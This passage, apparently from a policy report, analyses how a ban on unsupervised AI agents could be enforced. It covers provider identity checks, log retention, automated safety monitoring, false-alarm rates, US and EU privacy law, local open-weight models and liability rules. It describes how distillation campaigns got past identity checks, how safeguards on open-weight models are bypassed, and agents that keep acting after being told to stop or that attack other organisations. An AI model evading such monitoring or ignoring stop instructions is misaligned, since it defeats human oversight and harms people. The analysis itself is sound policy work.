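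## Identity checks and usage logs at AI providers

A government screening for illegal agents would probably start with the companies that run models for other people. Only these companies offer the most capable models, and they already bill customers, count the tokens each customer uses, and ban some customers for misuse. Making them enforce an agent ban looks far more practical than searching private computers. How intrusive this would be depends on what the companies can find out about their customers and how much of that information a government may demand.

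### Renting chips and using a model

Cloud companies rent out chips, while model providers sell access to finished models. Some companies do both, but an identity check gives different information in each business.

The month-long training run in the earlier example takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million if an hour on an H100 costs $2. Few customers spend that much in a month, so a cloud company could check those few thoroughly and leave everyone else alone. The agent in the earlier example writes about 4.3 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, it would cost less than $9 a day to run. Checking every account large enough to run such an agent would therefore mean checking hobbyists and small businesses.

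Cloud companies and model providers also differ in how much of their customers' work they can see. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes the protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their cloud customers. Customers can encrypt their data and keep the keys. They can also use confidential computing, which keeps the data inside isolated hardware that the cloud company cannot look into. A model provider, however, usually has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it.

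| | Company that rents out chips | Company that runs a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment details, IP address | Account and payment details, sometimes a passport |
| Amount of use | Number of chips and hours | Number, size and timing of requests |
| Content | Often nothing, if the customer uses encryption | Prompts and responses, for as long as the company keeps them |
| What it may not see | Whether the chips are running an agent | What the scaffold does on other computers, and who approved it |

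### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The United States came close to adopting a know-your-customer rule for chip rental. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report on large AI training runs, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The checks would have covered accounts with a foreign beneficial owner, according to another firm, Crowell & Moring, and the proposal included civil and criminal penalties.

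A report would have contained the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. These details fall on the third step of the intrusiveness scale, which covers accounts and volumes. But a company would have had to report a training run only if the model might have capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, such as denial-of-service attacks or generating misinformation. Lu points out that the draft did not explain how to determine this. A company cannot tell from the number of chips what a model can do, so one that took the duty seriously might have had to look at the customer's model or data.

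The proposal limited this problem by requiring companies to report only what they knew. But according to Gibson Dunn (2024), knowledge included being aware that something was highly probable, and officials could infer such awareness from wilful blindness. A company selling encryption it cannot break might reasonably have worried about that inference.

Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal rested on two executive orders. One, from 2021, dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. The other was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's policy database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document. The 2021 order still offers a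 basis for identity checks, but the duty to report training runs came from the revoked order.

Even if the department finished the rule, it would be a poor template for an agent ban. It covers only foreign customers, while a ban would also apply to Americans. It was also aimed at companies that rent out chips rather than companies that run models. Apart from sanctions and export controls, identity checks at American model providers depend mostly on their own policies.

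### What model providers ask of their customers

In April 2026 TechRadar reported that Anthropic would require identity documents for some uses of Claude, and that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. They must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal, but does not store copies.

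Most providers also limit service by region, but their rules differ. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI blocks direct access from China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網, reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because American export controls did not extend to Singapore. How well a regional limit works therefore depends on how the provider defines a customer, since a company can satisfy some definitions by registering a subsidiary abroad.

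Identity checks establish who an account holder is and where they are located. Like the identifiers that some agents carry, these checks do not show whether anyone is supervising the work, so a provider enforcing an agent ban would also need usage logs.

### What model providers keep

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The logs may contain prompts, responses, and the output of software that classifies them. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Some customers can get approval for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store the content of their requests after answering them. OpenAI can withdraw this option from particular customers for particular models after warning them in writing.

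| Arrangement | What content OpenAI keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses, in logs kept for up to 30 days | OpenAI, to enforce its policies |
| Zero data retention | None, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse | Staff, for those images only |
| Private retention | Encrypted content | Software only, unless the law requires human review |
| Safety retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Software and staff |

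How long OpenAI keeps an agent's records depends on who runs the scaffold. Its API for hosted agents is not eligible for zero data retention, and OpenAI keeps the records until the customer deletes them. A customer who writes her own scaffold can use the ordinary API, which is eligible. If she has approval for zero data retention, OpenAI keeps no transcript of her agent's requests. An authority relying on existing logs would therefore learn most about customers who use a provider's own agent service, but a ban on developers could already control that service through product tests.

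Anthropic has gone further for its strongest models. By August 2026 it required business customers using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Agents are a large part of the reason for such rules. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when an agent continues to act after its user has told it to stop. A safety system that examines each request separately and keeps no record of it may miss this.

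OpenAI's answer is a method called Private Safety Processing, which it began testing with customers in August and listed as an option in its data rules by November:

1. The content stays on computers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that the customer controls.
2. Software looks for signs of misuse across related interactions.
3. If it finds any, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of the problem but cannot see the content.
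4. The customer receives the full alert and may share content with OpenAI to contest it.

With a reliable test for forbidden autonomy, a provider might be able to enforce an agent ban in a similar way, which would be much less intrusive than having employees read transcripts. But staff who cannot see the content cannot tell when an alert is false, so an innocent customer may have to hand over the conversation to clear herself. This would matter little if false alerts were rare, but they might not be under a ban that covers everyone.

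### How well identity checks hold

The distillation dispute tests providers' checks. Anthropic bars several Chinese companies from using Claude, but accuses them of secretly training their models on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. One network managed more than 20,000 such accounts at once. In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, as 台灣產經新聞網 reported.

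The problem continued after identity checks began. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Anthropic was asking only some users for documents at the time, so stricter checks might have worked better. It now requires proof of identity from accounts that show signs of reselling access or operating from unsupported countries, and bans those that don't provide it.

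Dividing the exchanges by the number of accounts shows why a simple limit on use would have missed some of this activity.

| Campaign | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

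Many ordinary people send a chatbot six messages a day. Anthropic found these campaigns by linking activity across accounts and looking for requests typical of distillation, not just by checking each customer's name and message volume.

The figures leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect, and Anthropic made the attributions itself. But three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a similar accusation in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, and describes how they got around regional limits.

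The companies collecting training data had a great deal of money and a strong commercial motive. Someone who wants an agent to pay her bills unsupervised is unlikely to obtain a false identity for it, so identity checks might deter most casual violations of an agent ban. They would work much less well against criminals or foreign governments, whose agents probably worry legislators most. A determined offender also needs far less access than a company collecting training data, since one account may be enough to run an agent.

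A false identity can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Some access in the distillation campaigns came through credentials stolen from legitimate customers. An authority that traced a forbidden agent to such a customer might search her records before realising she had done nothing wrong.

Investigations can also expose people who have no account with the provider. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude. The traffic included the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of those users, who had no reason to think Anthropic would see this information.

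The three agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious prompts as well as suspicious accounts, compare what customers use with what they pay for, and share information with each other. This is sensible advice against distillation, but it means that the usual remedy when account checks fail is to inspect content. Enforcement of a ban on agents would probably also move from checking accounts to inspecting content.

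### A billion sessions a day

Better screening would not remove the need to look at innocent people's sessions, because there are so many of them. Suppose that providers handle a billion sessions a day and that one in 100,000 involves a forbidden agent. Suppose also that their software correctly classifies 99% of forbidden sessions and 99% of lawful ones. All these numbers are invented, and the accuracy is generous given how little a provider can see of an agent's permissions. Each day the software would produce:

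- 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900 correct flags, and 100 missed violations;
- 999,990,000 × 0.01 ≈ 10 million false flags.

Only about one flagged session in 1,000 would involve a violation. If each flag took five minutes to check, the work would require more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. For half the flags to be correct while still catching 99% of violations, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

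Checks on data centres would produce far fewer false alarms. With 1,000 data centres and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about the rate Kimpson and colleagues got from a day of simulated power readings, each round of checks would produce one false alarm on average, and an inspector could visit that site. The same rate applied to the billion sessions would produce a million false flags a day. The difference comes mainly from the number of things being checked, so it shrinks if falling compute thresholds bring more sites under a cap. With 100,000 sites, each round would produce 100 false alarms on average.

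A provider would not have to act on every flag. Somebody who runs a forbidden agent all week gives the software several chances to notice. Suppose that every account has one session a day and that the provider investigates only after five flags in seven days. It would still catch nearly all persistent violators. If the software's mistakes were random, it would wrongly investigate an innocent account in any given week with a probability of about

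21 × 0.01⁵ ≈ 2 in a billion,

where 21 is the number of ways to choose five days out of seven.

Some mistaken flags would recur for the same users. A library that has its archive translated every night would look suspicious each time, as would a programmer who approves her agent's work in a separate window. Waiting for repeated flags would filter out accidental errors but not those caused by unusual, lawful habits. It would also give an offender time to act, which matters if a single session could cause serious harm. The provider would have to record which accounts it flagged, though it would not need to keep the conversations.

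### What American law would probably allow

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but under the third-party doctrine it generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials, which the telephone company recorded for its own business purposes. Lu expects courts to treat payment details, usage logs and the amount of compute a customer buys the same way.

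The First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, is probably not a serious obstacle to such reports either. Courts generally let the government require a business to disclose facts if they are uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A cloud company could hardly argue that the number of chips a customer rented is controversial. The government could therefore probably require companies to report usage metrics, and a compute cap could rely heavily on them.

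Customers may have a stronger privacy claim over content. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data have a reasonable expectation of privacy, much like people who lock a briefcase. The Supreme Court has not decided this question, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never given a text constitutional protection. Lu replies that nobody can work out an encryption key from general knowledge, and cites later Supreme Court decisions that gave mobile phones and location records extra protection because they reveal so much about people's lives.

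Another objection to a law forcing companies to decrypt customers' data is that they would have to write software that breaks their own privacy promises. Some courts treat code as speech, so Lu considers such an order compelled speech and thinks a general requirement would probably be unconstitutional. Other scholars reply that encryption code is purely functional and therefore not speech. A 2016 dispute over whether Apple had to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone might have settled the question, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved it.

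Lu's analysis concerns cloud companies and training runs, so it applies to agents only by analogy. Token counts and timestamps would probably be reportable. Transcripts are harder to classify because a model provider receives them in readable form, which weakens the argument from encryption. They might still be protected, since in *United States v. Warshak* a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect their emails to remain private even though their provider can read them.

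An agent ban might also require providers to make judgements instead of reporting facts. Lu thinks requiring a company to assess whether a model could be used maliciously may be too subjective for the lenient standard that applies to factual reports. Deciding whether an agent acted too autonomously would be at least as subjective, unless the law defined autonomy by something software could measure.

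### European limits on keeping everyone's data

European courts have objected to the mass retention of communications records even when the records leave out what people said or wrote. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Companies had to keep these records on all their customers for between six months and two years. The court found the measure disproportionate, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime.

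In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court said governments may instead require records of customers' civil identity. To fight serious crime, they may also order companies to keep traffic data on particular groups or places, and to keep all users' IP addresses for a limited time. They may order companies to keep everyone's traffic data only while they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The court set a similar condition for automated analysis of everyone's traffic data, and required a person to re-examine any match before the authorities act against someone. In the invented example, this review requirement alone would require the 100,000 reviewers.

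Content has even stronger protection. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. Governments cannot justify such a violation by citing a good purpose.

These judgments concern communications between people, and it is not settled how far they apply to conversations with a model. But they interpret the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also covers other kinds of personal data. On this reasoning, a court would probably uphold a know-your-customer rule for model providers, but probably not a duty to keep everybody's prompts in case someone was running an unlawful agent. The EU AI Act does require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That duty is easier to justify because it applies to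 particular systems with particular uses, not to everyone who talks to a model.

### Whether existing screening makes a ban less intrusive

Supporters of an agent ban can reply that providers' software already checks prompts for signs of weapons development, hacking and fraud. OpenAI keeps most API customers' prompts for up to 30 days by default. A ban would add one more thing to look for in text that the software already scans. Customers whose sessions are never flagged might lose almost no additional privacy.

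This is a strong reply for ordinary accounts, and it shows that an agent ban should not be compared with a world in which conversations are private. It is weaker for the rest of the system. Misuse screening looks for requests that most customers never make, whereas highly autonomous work is already common, especially among experienced Claude Code users. A strict ban would therefore flag many people who had broken the rule without doing harm. The consequences would also be heavier, since a provider can close an account but a government can fine or prosecute.

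The legal position of screening depends on whether it is voluntary. According to Lu, American courts have let companies search customers' files for images of child sexual abuse without treating the companies as government agents, because they had their own business reasons for searching. The law requires companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. If a statute ordered providers to search every session for forbidden autonomy, a court could well decide that they were searching on the government's behalf, and the Fourth Amendment would apply.

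Automated screening also raises the question of who may read a flagged session. Two federal appeals courts have ruled against officials who opened material that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others have allowed it. The stricter rule applies in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Under that rule, officials would generally need a warrant to read a session unless the company's staff had read it first. Millions of false flags would therefore require either employees to read a great many sessions or officials to apply for a great many warrants.

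A government could avoid most of this by requiring providers only to identify heavy users, test the agents they host, and report violations that they find through existing screening. This rule would fit the way courts have treated images of child abuse and would add little intrusion, but it would miss many agents that customers build themselves, particularly when those customers have zero data retention.

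To check these customers, the government would have to abolish zero data retention, rely on software like OpenAI's, or audit the customers directly. The customers include organisations that handle health records, financial data and unpublished research, so the added intrusion would be considerable. Dean and Larsen's logs for monitoring companies' compute leave out transcripts under zero data retention because they are meant to check the company, whereas an agent ban would have to check its customers. Some of those customers would probably respond by renting chips and running an open-weight model under encryption, and the cloud company would then see little more than the number of chips and the hours they ran.

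## Agents that run on privately owned computers

People can also buy a computer and run an open-weight model at home. Running a model locally creates no account, token count or transcript at a provider, so a ban that relied on providers would not reach these people. The harm they could do depends on how capable a model their computers can hold and how soon it arrives after the models that only providers can run.

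### What fits in a home computer's memory

To generate text at a useful speed, a computer has to keep the model's weights in fast memory. They take up

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

bytes. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to fewer bits, a step known as quantisation, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate.

Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 27 billion weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 54 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes new laptops and desktops designed for local AI, the best versions of which have 128 GB.

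| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | What can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | A computer with 128 GB |
| 8 | 27 GB | One RTX 5090, with 5 GB left over |
| 4 | About 15 GB | One RTX 5090, with 17 GB left over |
| Just under 2 | 5.9 GB | Many ordinary laptops |

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the 15 GB figure for an earlier version, Qwen3.6 27B. It exceeds the formula's 13.5 GB because such files keep some numbers at higher precision. The smallest version in the table is also a real product, a 5.9 GB model based on Qwen3.8 27B that the company PrismML released in November 2026. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* describes how the company made the model better at long series of tool calls.

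Rounding to 4 bits typically lowers a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, by one to three points (Qwen3.6 27B scores 46). Rounding to below 2 bits probably lowers it more. An agent also needs memory for the record of its task. If each token of the record took up 100 kilobytes, 100,000 tokens would need 10 GB, which would fit on the RTX 5090 beside the 4-bit model but not beside the 8-bit one.

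The strongest open-weight models are far too big for any of these machines. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and need the memory of 18 H100s, two more than Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored.

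### How far local models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models running on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's findings on the subject, has no newer measurement for gaming cards.

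Newer measurements cover open-weight models of any size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking.

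| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (177 days for the best American one) |
| Epoch AI, average from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's number changes daily. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it fell another day behind each day after that. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at release.

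Such measurements can overstate or understate the lag. The first model to reach a given score has often been a little lucky. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this could favour closed models if testers run more of them, making the lag look longer than it is. Raschka, however, compares only models that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

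For hacking, the lag between open-weight and frontier models also seems to be shrinking. AISI estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Most of these figures describe models that need a server. For a home user with one gaming card, Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months is still the best estimate, and Mozilla's analysis gives a rough idea of what it means for autonomy. The length of the tasks that closed models can complete half the time doubles about every 5.5 months. A model that lags by 6 to 12 months would therefore manage tasks shorter by a factor of

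2^(6 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 2.1 to 2^(12 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 4.5.

When Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, a model running on a gaming graphics card would have managed tasks of 2.5 to 5.5 hours. This estimate assumes that small models do as well on long tasks as on the tests Epoch AI used. They probably don't, because they tend to struggle with long records.

### What local agents can do in practice

Some models that fit on a home computer now do well on tests of agents. Ripple-65B, from the American company Ricursive Intelligence, scored 80.52 out of 100 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. *Dense 65B models challenge MoE on agentic coding* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it scored slightly higher than a Meta model with 816 billion weights, more than 12 times as many. At 4 bits each, Ripple's 65 billion weights take up about 33 GB, which is slightly too much for an RTX 5090 but fits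 easily on a laptop with 128 GB of memory.

Test scores can be misleading, however. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released in November, beats Qwen3.8 27B on most published coding tests and writes about 200 tokens a second on two older gaming cards. But Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that in the first independent test of real coding work, the model read the code but edited no files. An agent that stops before making any changes would do little, whether harmful or useful.

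*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models could handle more than four-fifths of the reasoning questions it studied. This figure is optimistic for any one model, because it counts a question as answered if the best of more than 20 local models could answer it. Single questions are also easier than long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil the rest.

Larger open-weight models can already do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, the open-weight model best at hacking, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A provider that noticed such work could close the customer's account, but no provider can cut off someone who runs the model on a private server. The Decoder notes that users can also easily bypass the safeguards built into open-weight models, because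 nobody controls access to the models.

### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

China has tried to restrict agents on people's own machines. OpenClaw, written by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. It is a scaffold, and the model it uses may run on the same computer or on a provider's servers. One day in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it on their laptops. Fortune (2026) reports that they included students, retirees and office workers, and that local governments were offering grants to start-ups that built OpenClaw apps.

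A queue shows that an agent is popular, but not how many people keep using it. Download counts have the same weakness, as Stein found with published tools. To learn how many people ran such an agent, a government would have to collect the information from the software or the computers.

The same month, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes several measures:

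- The notices warned agencies and companies against installing OpenClaw on office devices, for security reasons.
- Some told recipients to notify their superiors if they had already installed it, so that the software could undergo security checks and possibly removal.
- Certain employees could not install it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network.
- According to one source, the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

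The industry ministry's vulnerability database also published security guidelines, and the central bank warned about AI in the financial sector, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. People on resale platforms began charging to uninstall the agent, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026).

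The Chinese authorities worried about data leaks rather than autonomy, and they did not ban the general public from using OpenClaw. They relied on employers, who own the office computers, run the networks and can discipline staff who don't report an installation. A government has no such intermediary in most homes. Even so, the restrictions extended to personal phones and, by one account, to relatives, which ranks at the highest level of the intrusiveness scale.

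The notices were also easier to enforce than an agent ban would be, because they named one program. An employee or inspector can check whether OpenClaw is on a computer. A ban on autonomy would have to cover every scaffold that does the same thing, including the ones people write for themselves, while allowing scaffolds that require a user's approval before acting.

### What it would take to police home computers

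Finding a model on someone's laptop would prove very little about whether they had broken a ban on autonomy, since the same file can run an unsupervised agent or just answer questions. An inspector would need the scaffold's settings and records, and perhaps the owner's explanation of how they used the model, just as when checking a provider's customers.

In the United States, officials normally need a warrant to search a home computer, and to get one they need grounds to suspect a crime. An agent running at home shows few outward signs, so officials would seldom have those grounds unless it had already caused trouble. The third-party doctrine makes it easier to obtain account data from providers, but it does not help when the owner has not shared the data with anyone.

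Monitoring built into computers would avoid house searches, but it would affect many more people. Suppose the law required a monitor in every machine with enough memory to run a capable agent. A 128 GB threshold would cover a small number of expensive computers and miss gaming cards. To cover PrismML's model, the threshold would have to be about 6 GB, which would include most computers people own. The monitor would have to track what programs do and who approved those actions, all day, on machines whose owners mostly never run an agent. Hackers who broke into the monitoring system could see the same information.

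A limit on the sale of powerful computers would be less intrusive, but it would not stop local agents from improving. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the most expensive MacBook Pro from May 2024 to May 2026. Its memory stayed at 128 GB, but the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The gain came almost entirely from better models and better ways of compressing them.

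Even Scher and colleagues, whose treaty relies on continuous inspection of data centres, do not think it would be "morally desirable" to monitor consumer computers.

Governments could instead stop developers from publishing the weights of new models. This rule would apply to a few dozen companies and would not require monitoring homes. It would not affect the models already on people's computers, since releasing weights with dangerous capabilities creates a risk of misuse that AISI calls persistent and irreversible. But local agents have improved mainly because developers kept releasing better models, so the rule could stop most further progress if Chinese developers also obeyed it.

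So far governments have shown little interest in this. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of new models reportedly excludes open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The article also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers Delangue's claim overstated because attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals.

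A compute cap could prevent some of these models from being trained. Ricursive Intelligence puts the cost of training Ripple-65B at $32 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 and the working speed assumed earlier, that would buy about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 23 times the draft treaty's limit. Even if only a twentieth of the money paid for the training run, the treaty would have forbidden it, and inspectors would have had to visit one developer instead of everyone who later downloaded the model. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that an agent ban requires closer monitoring, but it applies only to models that nobody has published yet.

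### How much the gap matters

A government might decide that it can leave home computers alone. One reason is that local agents are weaker and slower. To write each token, a computer has to read all the active weights from memory, so its speed is roughly the memory's reading speed divided by the size of those weights. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) works this out for a model with 70 billion weights, which takes up 38 GB at 4 bits:

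- on an Apple laptop chip that reads 400 GB a second, 400 ÷ 38 ≈ 10.5 tokens a second;
- on an H100 that reads 3,350 GB a second, 3,350 ÷ 38 ≈ 88 tokens a second.

The H100 costs about 20 times as much as the Apple laptop and draws 40 times the power. The laptop also slows down by another 30% to 50% once the record of the task exceeds about 10,000 tokens, which soon happens when an agent is working. That leaves perhaps six tokens a second, which is frustratingly slow for a person waiting for an answer but fast enough for an agent working unsupervised. In eight hours overnight, the agent would still write about 170,000 tokens, more text than most novels contain.

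People who run agents on home computers don't share the hardware with other customers, so they can partly make up for weaker models by running more attempts. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that a model with 7 billion weights, given eight attempts at once, matched or beat a single attempt by a model with 32 billion, while using less memory, time and energy. The paper leaves interactive coding agents for future work. Extra attempts, like higher token limits, probably help less where no program can check the result, such as when an agent negotiates with people.

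The weakness of models that run on privately owned computers is also only a temporary protection. A capability that is dangerous today in a model that only providers run will be about as dangerous when it reaches gaming cards, which Epoch AI estimates takes a year or less. AISI describes the delay in hacking abilities reaching these models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. Enforcement at providers could give people time to prepare in the same way. That time would be very useful if people can prepare for the harm, as with attacks on known software flaws, and much less useful if no defence exists.

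Supporters of lighter enforcement can also point out that large fleets of agents still need something like a data centre. About 1,200 agents coordinated during the attack on Hugging Face. Running each agent on its own RTX 5090 would take 1,200 cards, costing $3 million at the 2025 price. Each card can draw 575 watts, so the fleet would use about 690 kilowatts, as much as several hundred homes. An electricity company would notice a private house using that much power. Power use alone would not prove that the cards were running agents, but there would be few enough such sites to check in person. This argument is convincing for fleets in one place, but it does not help with a single capable agent or with thousands of people who each run one.

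Most harmful acts also involve somebody else's computer. An agent that defrauds people has to send messages and receive money, and one that breaks into a hospital's network has to connect to it. Banks, email companies and the hospital's own staff already watch for this activity, and they can see it whether the model runs in a data centre or on a home computer. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment without knowing whether a person or an agent ordered it.

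For crimes like these, the gap that home computers leave in an agent ban may be tolerable. But the bank would be enforcing the law against fraud, and would not notice the far larger number of local agents that pay bills or sort email without anyone's permission. Outsiders also would not see an agent that spends weeks planning an attack or designing a weapon on its owner's machine until the owner or the agent acted on the results. Bollinger and colleagues warn that the opportunity to detect agents from outside may be closing as people move them from the cloud to their own computers.

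## Incident investigation and liability after harm

A government could stop looking for forbidden agents and wait until one did damage. Investigators would then find out what had happened, and the people responsible would pay for the damage. Officials would read transcripts only after an incident, and only those relevant to it.

Liability after harm would replace an agent ban, not enforce it. A traveller whose agent buys a flight to Lisbon without asking her has broken a strict ban, even if she is happy with the flight. Under a liability rule, she and the agent's developer owe nothing unless somebody suffers a loss. The rule therefore has to be judged by how much harm it prevents and how much monitoring that requires.

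### Strict liability and safe harbours

Anthony Aguirre proposes such a rule in Keep the Future Human. Liability would depend on how autonomous, general and capable a system is. Anyone who created or operated a system that ranked high on all three would face strict, joint and several liability, and in some cases personal criminal liability.

Under strict liability, a victim has to show that the system caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose an agent causes a loss of €1 million, and a court puts 60% of the responsibility on the developer, 30% on the company that deployed the agent and 10% on the maker of a tool it used. If the deployer is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the victim gets €700,000. If liability is joint and several, the victim can collect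 the full million from the developer, which then bears the loss from the deployer's bankruptcy.

Systems that lack one of the three properties could qualify for a safe harbour, which means that ordinary fault-based liability applies instead.

| Example | What it lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A trustworthy personal assistant with limited abilities | High capability | Lower liability |
| A self-driving car | Generality | Existing regulation, with no added liability |
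| A powerful general model that only answers questions | Autonomy | Lower liability |

A developer could also qualify for the safe harbour by showing that a system used little compute or had strong enough safety guarantees. Each route would require the developer to make a safety case, meaning a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system qualifies.

Aguirre's scheme reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, usually from documents that only the developer holds, so a developer that keeps few records may be harder to sue. Under the scheme, the developer needs records to prove that its system was narrow or passive. It would therefore want to keep test results, compute figures, and lists of the tools and permissions it gave each agent, even if no inspector ever asked for them.

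The scheme might also lead companies to monitor their customers. A developer that may have to pay for a customer's carelessness has good reason to find out who its customers are and what their agents do. It could require customers to share transcripts as a condition of service. Companies would then do some of the monitoring that the government had given up, under private contracts to which constitutional limits on searches mostly don't apply.

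Courts would still have to decide how autonomous a system was, but only for systems that had caused harm. The hardest cases would involve a model that its developer had shown to be passive and that a customer had then put in a scaffold. As the agent's operator, the customer would be liable but might be unable to pay damages. The court would have to decide whether the developer could keep its safe harbour when it could easily have foreseen that someone would run the model in a loop.

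### What investigators need to know

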